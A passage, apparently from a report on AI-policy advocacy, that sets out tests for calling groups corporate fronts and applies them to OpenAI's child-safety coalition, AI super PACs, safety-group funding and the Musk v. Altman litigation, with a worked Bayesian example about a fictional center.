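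To call a group a front, a reviewer has to show that a sponsor founded, funded or directed it, and that the group did not plainly disclose this to the people whose support it sought. Funding is the weakest of these links. Apollonio and Bero cite research in which nearly 90 percent of American advocacy groups admitted that they depended mainly on outside patrons. A group that hides a large donor but makes its own decisions has misled people about its funding. But people who call a group a front usually mean that a sponsor decides what it says, and that requires evidence of direction, such as the opinion articles that RJ Reynolds wrote for others to sign. Without such evidence, "undisclosed funding" is the safer description.

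A reviewer should judge disclosure from the point of view of the person the group approached. Disclosure in a state database is useful to a journalist but does little for a parent reading the group's website. The best place to look is the message that asked for support, to see whether someone who read it with ordinary care would have known who was behind it.

As with METR's reviews of Anthropic, agreement proves little about whether a group is independent. A public fight between the group and its sponsor over something that could cost the sponsor a lot of money is much better evidence that the sponsor is not in control.

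Checklists of outward signs can help identify groups to investigate. GEM Wiki's *Front groups* lists signs such as very low membership fees, repeated claims to be "independent" and a custom-painted bus for national tours, but warns against relying on just a few of them. Apollonio and Bero suggest asking how a new group can afford its activities. In 1995, reporters could have asked who was paying for rallies in twelve states and an airplane towing the coalition's logo.

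### What front campaigns do to opinion

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested how people respond to a front and to its exposure. The study involved 204 students at three Midwestern universities and lasted four weeks. In the first week, the researchers identified an issue on which each student favored government action: protecting wetlands, controlling drug prices under Medicare or reducing litter. In the second week, some students read a general warning about groups with misleading names, while others read an unrelated article.

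In the third week, each student read a press release based on the website of a real group that the researchers had classified as a front. The groups were the National Wetlands Coalition, Citizens for Better Medicare and Keep America Beautiful. Each group's name suggested support for the student's cause, but the group opposed the government action the student favored. In the last week, the student read a news-style article that exposed the group and named a corporate sponsor (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola).

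| Average rating on a scale of 1 to 7 | At the start | After the group's message | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| The group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| The sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The group's message slightly reduced support for government action and made the group look more credible. Revealing the sponsor reversed most of the effect on support and left both the group and its sponsor less credible than at the start. The sponsor's small rise in credibility before then was not statistically significant, as expected, since students did not yet know about the sponsor.

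The early warning helped a little. After the group's message, average support fell from 5.62 to 5.45 among students who had read the warning and from 5.51 to 5.13 among the others. Pfau and colleagues describe the protection as relatively weak.

The researchers also acknowledge that students are unrepresentative and that the experiment made them pay more attention than people usually give to a press release. All the students read the front's message and then the exposure, so no comparison group skipped either one. Outside a laboratory, many people who see a campaign never see the article exposing it. The researchers measured opinions soon after the students read each text, so the damage to the sponsors may have faded later.

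The students could not check the article that exposed the group, and a false article might have hurt an honest group just as much. This is a good reason to demand evidence before calling a group a front, especially a small nonprofit that depends on its reputation.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The clearest AI case began with a California bill to restrict chatbots for minors, sponsored by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. Lobbyists for OpenAI and others in the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. CalMatters (2026) reported that Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one that largely reflected existing law.

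On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Most of what we know about OpenAI's next steps comes from an investigation by The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet. Other publications summarized the investigation that spring. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), written for a company that sells privacy software, is the fullest summary.

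According to that summary, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* puts the founding after February, when the ballot measure had stalled and its backers turned to the legislature. The earlier date is more credible because OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing signed on January 22, already names the coalition. The coalition did not debut publicly until March 17, which may explain the confusion.

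OpenAI also "entirely funded" the coalition, according to The Standard, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the whole campaign for the Act, but notes that the coalition's share is unclear.

There is less evidence about who directed the coalition than about who founded and funded it. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, states that OpenAI directed it. The members evidently did not. Two of the fourteen organizations listed at the launch left after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and another learned of it only when the Standard called. An organization that doesn't know who is paying for a coalition is unlikely to be running it. The remaining candidates are OpenAI and the public affairs firms that worked for the committee.

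OpenAI did not hide its support for the Act, which complicates the case. Common Sense Media (2026) named the company in the headline of its announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported the partnership the same day. The committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI," and Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. RJ Reynolds disclosed nothing comparable publicly. However, California law requires a sponsored committee to put the sponsor in its name, so the filing is better evidence that OpenAI obeyed the law than that it wanted supporters to know about its role.

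The messages to those supporters were much less open. Zukas reports that emails sent to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense." OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer. In March, the coalition asked groups to endorse a set of child safety principles, this time without naming OpenAI even in fine print. Neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading."

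Even readers who had followed the January news about OpenAI's role had little reason to connect it with the March emails, because the January announcement concerned a ballot measure and the emails asked for support for general principles. Some news coverage would also have led viewers to think that the coalition already existed and that OpenAI had decided to help. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition.

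The fine print may have disappeared for an innocent reason. Zukas describes it as legally required, and the law may have required it on material about the ballot measure but not on a list of principles. If so, its removal shows only that OpenAI's consultants disclosed no more than they had to.

OpenAI's interests and children's safety conflicted most directly over lawsuits. At least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations they linked to ChatGPT. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two other groups objected that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress caused by chatbots. They also pointed out that it would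 be hard to amend because changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

Common Sense replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on young people and AI, but did not directly answer the criticisms. However, it had fought OpenAI over the earlier bill and had written the merged text. Its founder, Jim Steyer, presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted. That is a normal political compromise, and it makes Common Sense an ally of OpenAI on this measure but not a front.

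The Standard called the principles that the coalition circulated in March "vague but fairly uncontroversial." Endorsing them would not have forced anyone to choose between OpenAI's interests and children's. A list of child safety groups that endorsed them could still have helped OpenAI, because legislators might have mistaken it for independent support of the company's approach. Assembly members whose offices the coalition had named as collaborators told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill.

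By August, OpenAI was lobbying in its own name. OpenAI (2026) asked Newsom to sign Senate Bill 1119, which required independent audits and limited advertising aimed at young people. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the bill, had also written the one Newsom vetoed in 2025. In the letter, O'Leary openly claimed "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act." OpenAI's support for audits is some evidence against the theory that it only wanted to block regulation, though the company may also have preferred this bill to a stricter one.

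Zukas suggests another motive for OpenAI. Sam Altman chairs World, whose identity checks could become more valuable if the law required chatbots to verify ages. The conflict of interest is real, but nobody has shown that it influenced OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also had an obvious reason, unrelated to World, to want a say in how California regulated ChatGPT.

On this evidence, the coalition acted as a front when it approached groups in February and March, hoping to use their names. OpenAI created and paid for the coalition, but its messages presented it as something else. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, reviewed the website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing." *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) uses that term for lobbyists sponsoring an interest group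 that pretends to be a grassroots movement. The coalition did not act as a front with state officials and reporters, because OpenAI's name was on its registration.

In OpenAI's known reply, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*, the company and coalition members said, "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation." That may be a sincere account of their aims, but it does not address the complaint that groups had lent their names without knowing whom they were helping. OpenAI had not responded to Gizmodo by the time Gizmodo published its article.

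A few months later, the company endorsed a standard that the coalition had failed to meet. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, asked advocacy groups to "be honest about whom they represent" and not to use astroturfing. It also stated that no outside political group spoke for the company, which is hard to reconcile with a committee that the company had founded, financed and registered under its own name. The company was much more open about its November gift for research on children's safety. *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* gives the amount, $2 million, and the recipient, so other researchers can take the company's interest into account when they read the results.

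### Build American AI, Acutus and Innovation Council Action

Critics have accused several other groups of serving the AI industry under neutral names. Much of the reporting comes from Model Republic, a publication of the advocacy group The Midas Project. The Midas Project has a stake in the result because it campaigns to hold AI companies, above all OpenAI, to their promises, and because OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. Contracts and company registrations that its reporters find are still worth considering, but readers should check the documents and treat the reporters' interpretation with more caution.

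Build American AI is openly the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation. The claim that both are fronts for OpenAI is disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, but a company spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them," as quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter whose author challenges the denial.

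Brockman's donation alone is not enough to conclude that the super PAC Leading the Future is an OpenAI front, because a president's personal gift is not the same as a company's, even when both would benefit from the same policy. OpenAI denies directing the super PAC or being able to see into its operations. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argues that this denial seems to contradict The Wall Street Journal's reporting about Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's public policy work. If Lehane helped create or plan the super PAC as part of his job, the denial would be misleading, and the case for calling the super PAC a front would be much stronger.

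Voters may not learn who funds a political advertisement even when the donors are public, because few people who see one will look up the super PAC behind it. The super PAC's name may not help them either. The Revolving Door Project reports that Leading the Future has spent over $15 million in ten Democratic House primaries through a super PAC called Think Big, and over $8 million in eighteen Republican races through one called American Mission. Neither name mentions AI. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so the entry under "who pays" should be "partly unknown."

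Acutus, a news site, is accused of serving the industry's political campaign. Readers expect a news site to disclose who pays for its articles, so secret industry money would be a more serious deception there than at a group that campaigns openly. If Acutus and an industry group had only hired the same consultant, that would be a reason to investigate further but not proof of control, since consultants work for many clients at once. Evidence that a sponsor paid for particular articles or approved drafts would show that the sponsor was directing the coverage.

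Innovation Council Action openly supports President Trump's AI policies. It would be a front only if a company or donor had created or controlled it without disclosing it. The group's agreement with AI companies about regulation cannot show this, because many people who support the president's policies would agree with those companies anyway. A reviewer needs to know who formed the group, who supplied its first large donations and who can replace its leaders.

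### The same test for safety groups

Opponents of regulation accuse "Anthropic allies" of being behind apparently independent safety groups. The claim is hard to test because "allies" could mean the company itself, employees giving their own money, early investors, or people who simply agree with Anthropic about the dangers of AI. Only the company, or someone acting for it, could make a group Anthropic's front.

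Public First Action is the best group to examine because Anthropic has given it $40 million. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. The group may depend on Anthropic's money, and it favors rules that could burden Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic has publicly acknowledged its support and the group hasn't hidden the company's role. Voters who see an ad from one of its super PACs, however, may not learn that an AI company helped pay for it. An objection to this practice at Think Big would apply equally to Public First Action.

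Other safety groups are connected to Anthropic only through a donor. Good Ventures, the foundation of early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, made a grant to the Center for AI Safety in the year to June 2023, so a map of funding would link the center to Anthropic through him. But the center organized the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, three weeks after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. A group under Anthropic's direction would very likely not have told investors at that moment that the company was unsafe.

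This shows only that Anthropic does not control the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz might tolerate criticism of one investment, and the center may no longer rely on a grant from several years ago. Still, it shows why a shared donor is poor evidence that one organization directs the other, even when the donor has a large financial interest in one of them.

Critics who describe a "doomer industrial complex" make a broader accusation, that a few rich donors have created the appearance of a movement by funding hundreds of groups. Funding is concentrated, but the largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, publishes many of its grants, and the groups pursue strategies that are hard to combine. A single director with a single plan would probably not fund both MIRI and METR. MIRI, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, while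 METR, which has received Open Philanthropy money through RAND, has staff working inside Anthropic to evaluate its models.

Critics could answer that the donors want to dominate every part of the debate, so disagreement among grantees is part of the plan. That claim is almost impossible to disprove, since agreement and disagreement would both support it. Better evidence would be a donor's draft that several groups published as their own, or a grant that ended because the recipient refused to repeat a message. Investigators found evidence like this in RJ Reynolds's files.

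Suppose ten groups with the same funder sign a letter supporting mandatory tests for AI models. If the funder chose groups that already favored such tests, the letter is almost no evidence that the funder directs them. But a legislator may think ten independent groups reached the same conclusion, and would reasonably want to know that they share a funder. The groups could fix this by naming their largest funders in the letter. A public grants database is not enough, for the same reason that a state filing was not enough for the groups that OpenAI's coalition approached.

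### OpenAI's search for Musk among its critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed small advocacy groups that had also criticized the change, to test whether they had a hidden sponsor. The groups included Encode, which works on AI policy, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that O'Leary described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, replied that Encode was "an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this."

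OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk had funded Encode. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. If Musk had secretly paid for the brief, the court and the public should have been told. A subpoena can also uncover payments that no tax return would reveal.

But Calvin reported that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, California's law on AI safety frameworks. Those messages might have helped OpenAI understand its opponents' political strategy, but they were an indirect way to find out whether Musk had paid those opponents. Answering a broad subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a company can spare more easily than a small nonprofit can. People who expect a subpoena may also become less willing to criticize the company.

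No evidence has emerged that Musk founded, funded or directed Encode. Encode filed a brief on the same side as Musk, but this shows only that both wanted the same result in one case, as a labor union and a business might both oppose a merger. Indirect donations do not show that a group is a front either. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, which indirectly connects him to any group the institute later funded. If that connection were enough to make a group a Musk front, OpenAI would be one too, since he helped found it and was one of its largest early donors.

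OpenAI could have asked each group for records of any payments from Musk or his companies and any instructions that came with them. Those records would have tested the accusation directly without giving OpenAI the rest of its critics' correspondence.

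## Deciding between drift, capture, concealment and honest revision

An organization with no hidden sponsor can still do something other than what it promised, and a reviewer then has to work out why. Drift, capture, concealment and honest revision tend to differ in when the change happened, who was told, what leaders wrote in private, who benefited from the mistakes, and how leaders responded when someone noticed.

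### What each signal favors

| What the reviewer finds | Explanation it favors | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The work shifted toward a funder's needs soon after a gift | Capture or concealment | Weak alone, moderate if similar groups without the gift did not shift |
| The shift began before any contact with the funder | Honest revision or drift | Moderate |
| Leaders announced the change and gave reasons before anyone asked | Honest revision | Strong |
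| Leaders never announced the change | Anything except honest revision | Moderate |
| Minutes and emails show small decisions but no discussion of the overall change | Drift | Moderate |
| Leaders wrote that supporters must not find out | Concealment | Very strong |
| Errors nearly always favor one party | Capture or concealment | Moderate, if the sample of errors is fair |
| After exposure, leaders corrected the record | Honest revision or drift | Weak |
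| After exposure, leaders denied what their own records show | Concealment | Strong |

Timing is easy to misread because the public date of a gift is often later than the first talks about it. Suppose a foundation and an institute begin talks in January, the institute changes its research agenda in March, and the foundation pays a grant in June. The change came before the money, but the institute may have made it to win the grant, so the reviewer needs to know when the talks began.

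An announcement is good evidence of honest revision if it reached the people who relied on the old goals before they next gave money or took a job. MIRI's 2024 announcement gave its donors a chance to reconsider before they gave again. A statement that follows a reporter's call is much weaker evidence, because by then staying silent would have hurt the organization. Leaders can also announce a real change but give the wrong reason for it.

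Internal documents are usually the best evidence of what leaders knew, but few are as clear as an order to hide something from donors. A blunt sentence in a private note may record a plan, a fear, a passing mood or an idea the writer later rejected. The writer's later actions can help show which it was. A lack of documents is only weak evidence of drift, because leaders with something to hide may avoid writing it down.

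An evaluator's honest mistakes should sometimes help a client and sometimes hurt it. If an evaluator made eight errors in its reports on a client, and each was equally likely to help or hurt the client, the chance that all eight would help is 1 in 256. But a critic who looked only for errors that helped the client would find only those. The client may also have read the drafts and corrected the errors that hurt it, which would bias the published reports even if the evaluator's staff were impartial.

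An organization's response to exposure is the easiest signal to fake, since its leaders know by then that people are watching. Epoch AI's staff admitted they should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. People who had made an honest mistake would admit it, but so would deceptive people with good advisers. Anger at the critic shows very little, because innocent people resent accusations too. A denial that contradicts the organization's own records is more informative, if the person who issued it had seen those records.

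### When companies fake it and when they muddle through

Crilly and colleagues investigated when companies deliberately neglect their policies. They compared 17 multinationals from seven industries in groups of two or three. Each group included a company that carried out its social responsibility policies consistently and at least one similar company that did so less consistently. From late 2005 to early 2007, they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union officials. All 17 companies had published ethical codes and 16 had joined the same United Nations initiative, so their stated commitments looked similar.

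The researchers compared the companies on four conditions: how easily a company could hide its conduct, whether outsiders agreed about what it should do, whether its managers agreed with one another, and whether they saw social responsibility as a business opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk. Two combinations of these conditions were associated with neglected policies.

Crilly and colleagues call deliberate decoupling "evasive." It occurred where companies could easily hide their conduct and managers saw the policy mainly as protection against risk. Three companies fit this pattern, and in each the unit responsible for the policy belonged to communications or corporate relations. An executive at one admitted that the company, despite its good communications department and awards for its reputation, still needed to change its behavior.

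In "emergent" decoupling, nobody at headquarters intends the gap. Outsiders make conflicting demands, managers disagree about what the policy means, and local units find their own solutions. Three other companies fit this pattern, although outsiders could see their conduct fairly well. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China found that even its headquarters staff knew too little about conditions there.

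Managers disagreed in both patterns, so disagreement alone does not help a reviewer tell them apart. A reviewer can learn more by asking which department runs the safety policy and whether leaders knew about the gap. A safety policy run by the press office is a sign of evasion. If a director knows less about the gap than the critics do, it probably developed unintentionally.

AI safety work is hard for outsiders to observe, which makes evasion easier. But one of the food companies in the study could have hidden its conduct just as easily as its competitor, and it carried out its policy anyway. Its managers thought suppliers and communities would cooperate with a company they trusted. A new policy also takes time to put into practice. One bank looked half-hearted in the interviews, but it had adopted its policy only in 2004, and later ratings suggested it was catching up.

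The study is small and includes no AI developers. By the researchers' measure, its two patterns account for a little over half of the decoupling they observed, and they caution that interviews from a single period cannot establish causes. They also did not measure dependence on a funder, so the study does not help in recognizing capture.

### Combining the signals

The reviewer can combine several signals using Bayes' rule. The reviewer first gives each explanation a *prior*, its probability before considering the signals, and then estimates each signal's *likelihood*, the probability of seeing it if that explanation is true. For each explanation, the reviewer multiplies the prior by the likelihoods and divides the result by the sum of these products across all the explanations. This gives the *posterior*, the explanation's probability after considering the signals.

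Suppose the fictional Hollin Center has shifted its work toward the needs of one new funder. It never announced the change, and it removed its donor list from its website. The reviewer wants to find the main explanation for the shift, and assumes that the two signals are independent given any one explanation. All the numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the shift | Likelihood of no announcement and no donor list | Product | Posterior |
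|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest revision | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.02 |
| Drift | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0180 | 0.26 |
| Capture | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0300 | 0.43 |
| Concealment | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0200 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.0695 | 1.00 |

Capture is now the most likely explanation, but it is still less likely than the other three combined. The probability of concealment has risen from 5 percent to 29 percent, which is enough to justify more investigation but not an accusation. The reviewer thought the shift itself was equally likely under capture and concealment, so the evidence that distinguished them was the missing donor list.

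The two signals may not be independent. Perhaps the new funder paid for a new website about its program, and the designers dropped many old pages, including the donor list. The shift would then make the removal more likely even if nobody wanted to hide anything. Suppose that, given the shift, the likelihood of the removal rises to 0.1 under honest revision, 0.4 under drift and 0.5 under capture, and stays at 0.8 under concealment. At the extreme, the removal might follow so automatically from the shift that it adds no information.

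| How the reviewer treats the second signal | Honest revision | Drift | Capture | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the shift | 2% | 26% | 43% | 29% |
| Partly a result of the shift | 3% | 33% | 46% | 18% |
| Adds nothing to the shift | 12% | 37% | 41% | 10% |

The probability of capture stays between 41 and 46 percent, but the probability of concealment falls by almost two-thirds from the top row to the bottom. A reviewer who counted one event as two signals could therefore come much too close to accusing Hollin's leaders of deceit. If archived copies of the website show that forty other pages vanished on the same day as the donor list, the redesign probably explains the list's removal, but if only the list vanished, the first row is closer to the truth.

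### Why honest observers disagree

Two people can accept every likelihood in the Hollin example and still reach different conclusions if their priors differ. A board member who has known the founders for years may think deceit very unlikely, while a journalist who has spent a career exposing front groups may think it fairly common.

| | Honest revision | Drift | Capture | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
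| Board member, before | 40% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Board member, after | 5% | 51% | 34% | 10% |
| Journalist, before | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Journalist, after | Under 1% | 7% | 32% | 61% |

The board member still thinks that Hollin drifted, and the journalist thinks that its leaders are hiding something. Both raised their odds of concealment relative to drift tenfold in response to the donor list, though each may suspect the other of ignoring it. They still disagree because they started with different estimates of how common deceit is, so arguing further about the list won't resolve their disagreement.

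New evidence could lead the board member and the journalist to favor the same explanation. Suppose they find a message in which Hollin's director asks staff to take down the donor list so that older supporters won't notice the new funder. If this message is ten times as likely under concealment as under capture, and at least forty times as likely as under drift or honest revision, the board member's probability of concealment rises to about 68 percent and the journalist's to about 95 percent. Both now think concealment is the best explanation, though they still differ in how confident they are.

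In practice, likelihoods are guesses, even when written to two decimal places. Estimating them is still useful because it makes people state what they expected before they saw the evidence. If someone gives a signal the same likelihood under every explanation, then by their own estimate it doesn't favor any of them.

### The founders' emails and Brockman's journal

Observers disagree about the same documents on OpenAI's move away from a purely nonprofit structure. Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million, sued over the change in 2024, and the litigation made many of the founders' private records public.

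The emails OpenAI (2024) published show that the founders discussed a for-profit company from the beginning. When Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit in November 2015, Musk replied that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp [an ordinary company] with a parallel nonprofit." In July 2017, Brockman recorded Musk as saying that a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now," and sent him a plan for a for-profit starting in 2018. In September, Musk had a public benefit corporation registered as a possible new home for OpenAI, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company."

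Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, objected on September 20 that this could give Musk permanent control over AGI. They conceded, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." Musk answered within minutes that they should leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding them unless they firmly committed to stay, rather than be "a fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that month that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure too.

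But in a journal entry for November 6, Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (The founders used "b-corp" for a public benefit corporation.) Brockman expected that Musk would "correctly" be able to say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit, just without Musk. Brockman also described converting OpenAI without Musk as "pretty morally bankrupt." Musk's lawyers presented these passages as evidence that the founders had knowingly given false assurances.

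OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and offered another reading. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. OpenAI says they refused because it would have been deceptive to accept those terms and later create a for-profit. It also says Musk and his staff knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit.

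The longer extract supports OpenAI's explanation of the passage about a lie. In the next lines, Brockman drafted a different message to Musk, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went, which looks like an attempt to avoid a false promise. The explanation is less convincing for the passage about not being honest. That passage could be a prediction of what Musk might fairly say if they took the deal and broke it, but the phrase "still wanting" suggests a wish they already had and had not fully shared. OpenAI's extract also includes the line "the true answer is that we want him out," which no one had told Musk in the published emails.

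OpenAI (2025) asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that Musk's gifts had not created a charitable trust (a legally binding duty to use them for a particular purpose), that Musk had no right to enforce one, and that the fraud claims came too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes her view that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive." At that stage, a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could agree with the person suing, so she did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

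The central factual dispute also appears in the order, where the judge cited assurances from late 2017 and early 2018 in which Altman and Brockman recommitted to the nonprofit structure. OpenAI denies that anyone told Musk they had accepted the proposed terms. Both could be true, because a person can refuse a contract and still give a looser assurance that misleads.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

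The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. OpenAI argued that that period had expired because his direct donations ended in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

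OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive, while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical. Molo is right that the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It never reached the question of whether a charitable trust existed, which the judge had called "a toss-up" in a ruling a year earlier (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But Savitt also has a point, because the verdict is some evidence that Musk had enough information to sue years earlier, which weakens any claim that OpenAI hid its change of structure for long. The verdict does not show what Musk knew in November 2017.

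A decision on the merits might not have settled the question of deceit either. Only the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to the jury, and leaders can breach a trust without lying to anyone. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie" and that five witnesses described him as dishonest. This affects how far to trust his account, but it is weak evidence about whether one particular assurance was deceitful.

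Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saying the verdict would create "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. In late November, a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), still described the case as a loss for Musk and mentioned no appeal, but it was mainly about a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI, which goes to trial in Texas in March 2027. OpenAI now writes on its website that "the court has affirmed" the May verdict, which appears to refer to the trial judge's acceptance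 of the advisory verdict, not a ruling on appeal.

### Which explanation fits OpenAI

Drift is a poor explanation for OpenAI's first change of structure, because its founders argued about the change for months, weighed alternatives and chose one. Capture by Microsoft does not explain the original decision either, since the founders were planning a for-profit in 2017 and Microsoft first invested in 2019. They did need outside money, and investors wanted a return, as Fortune (2025) explained. But the funder with the most power over them in 2017 was Musk, who told Brockman that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash, and they turned down his terms even though doing so put his funding at risk.

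Honest revision fits the public change in March 2019 fairly well. OpenAI announced the new for-profit, explained why it needed capital, and sent Musk the announcement in advance. By OpenAI's account, Musk only asked it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit. Later changes need separate judgments. Musk alleged that Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits, and capture would be a more plausible explanation for that. Testing that explanation would require records of what Microsoft asked for and what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

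The evidence for concealment is strongest for the months around November 2017. Musk clearly knew that a for-profit was possible, because he had set one up. But he may not have known that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted one without him while he was hearing that they favored the nonprofit. If he didn't know, they were not fully candid with their largest donor. That is a serious charge, but much narrower than Musk's claim that they stole a charity.

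Musk also knew far more than most people who relied on OpenAI's promises. An employee who joined in 2017 because OpenAI was a nonprofit, or a donor who gave less than Musk, may never have heard about these negotiations. The founders' emails with Musk do not show what such employees and donors were told, and those people might have a better complaint than he did.

OpenAI's response since then does not help much. It published longer extracts from the journal, including some embarrassing lines, which was more useful than a bare denial, but it chose which extracts to print. Its website also attributes Musk's lawsuits to "jealousy" and a wish to derail a competitor, but his accusations could be accurate even if those were his motives.

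### The cost of each mistake

A false accusation of concealment can drive away an honest organization's donors and staff, and a small nonprofit may not survive long enough to clear its name. It can also make other organizations less open, because leaders who see a rival punished for publishing a change of goals may change theirs quietly. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigns can lead executives to treat a policy as a risk to manage, so they follow the letter of the rules and spend money on politics instead of improving what they do.

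The harm from missing a real case is harder to see. Donors keep paying for work they did not choose, employees spend years on it, and regulators may rely on an evaluator that serves the company it tests. Researchers exposed RJ Reynolds's coalition too late to help the legislators who had met its lobbyists.

A reviewer can compare these harms. Let *p* be the probability of concealment, *F* the harm from a false accusation and *M* the harm from missing a real case. An accusation is worth making only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so *p* must exceed *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a missed case, the reviewer should be more than 80 percent sure of concealment before making one. At Hollin, where *p* is 0.29, an accusation would make sense only if missing a real case would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as accusing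 the center falsely.

A reviewer can usually act without accusing an organization of anything. Asking Hollin why it removed the donor list takes little effort, even if the answer is innocent. A donor deciding whether to renew a grant might consider capture and concealment equally good reasons to stop, and their combined probability is 72 percent. A journalist could report what the evidence supports, which is that Hollin shifted its work toward a new funder, removed its donor list and announced neither change. Hollin could then explain itself without first having to prove that its leaders are not liars.

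## Governance that holds an organization to its purpose

Once a reviewer has decided why an organization left its stated goals, the next step is to choose safeguards against a repeat. Some safeguards are legal duties, and others are rules that an organization adopts for itself. It helps to know what each one binds, who can enforce it and how someone could undo it. A safeguard is weakest when only the people it restrains can enforce it.

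### Purpose clauses and attorneys general

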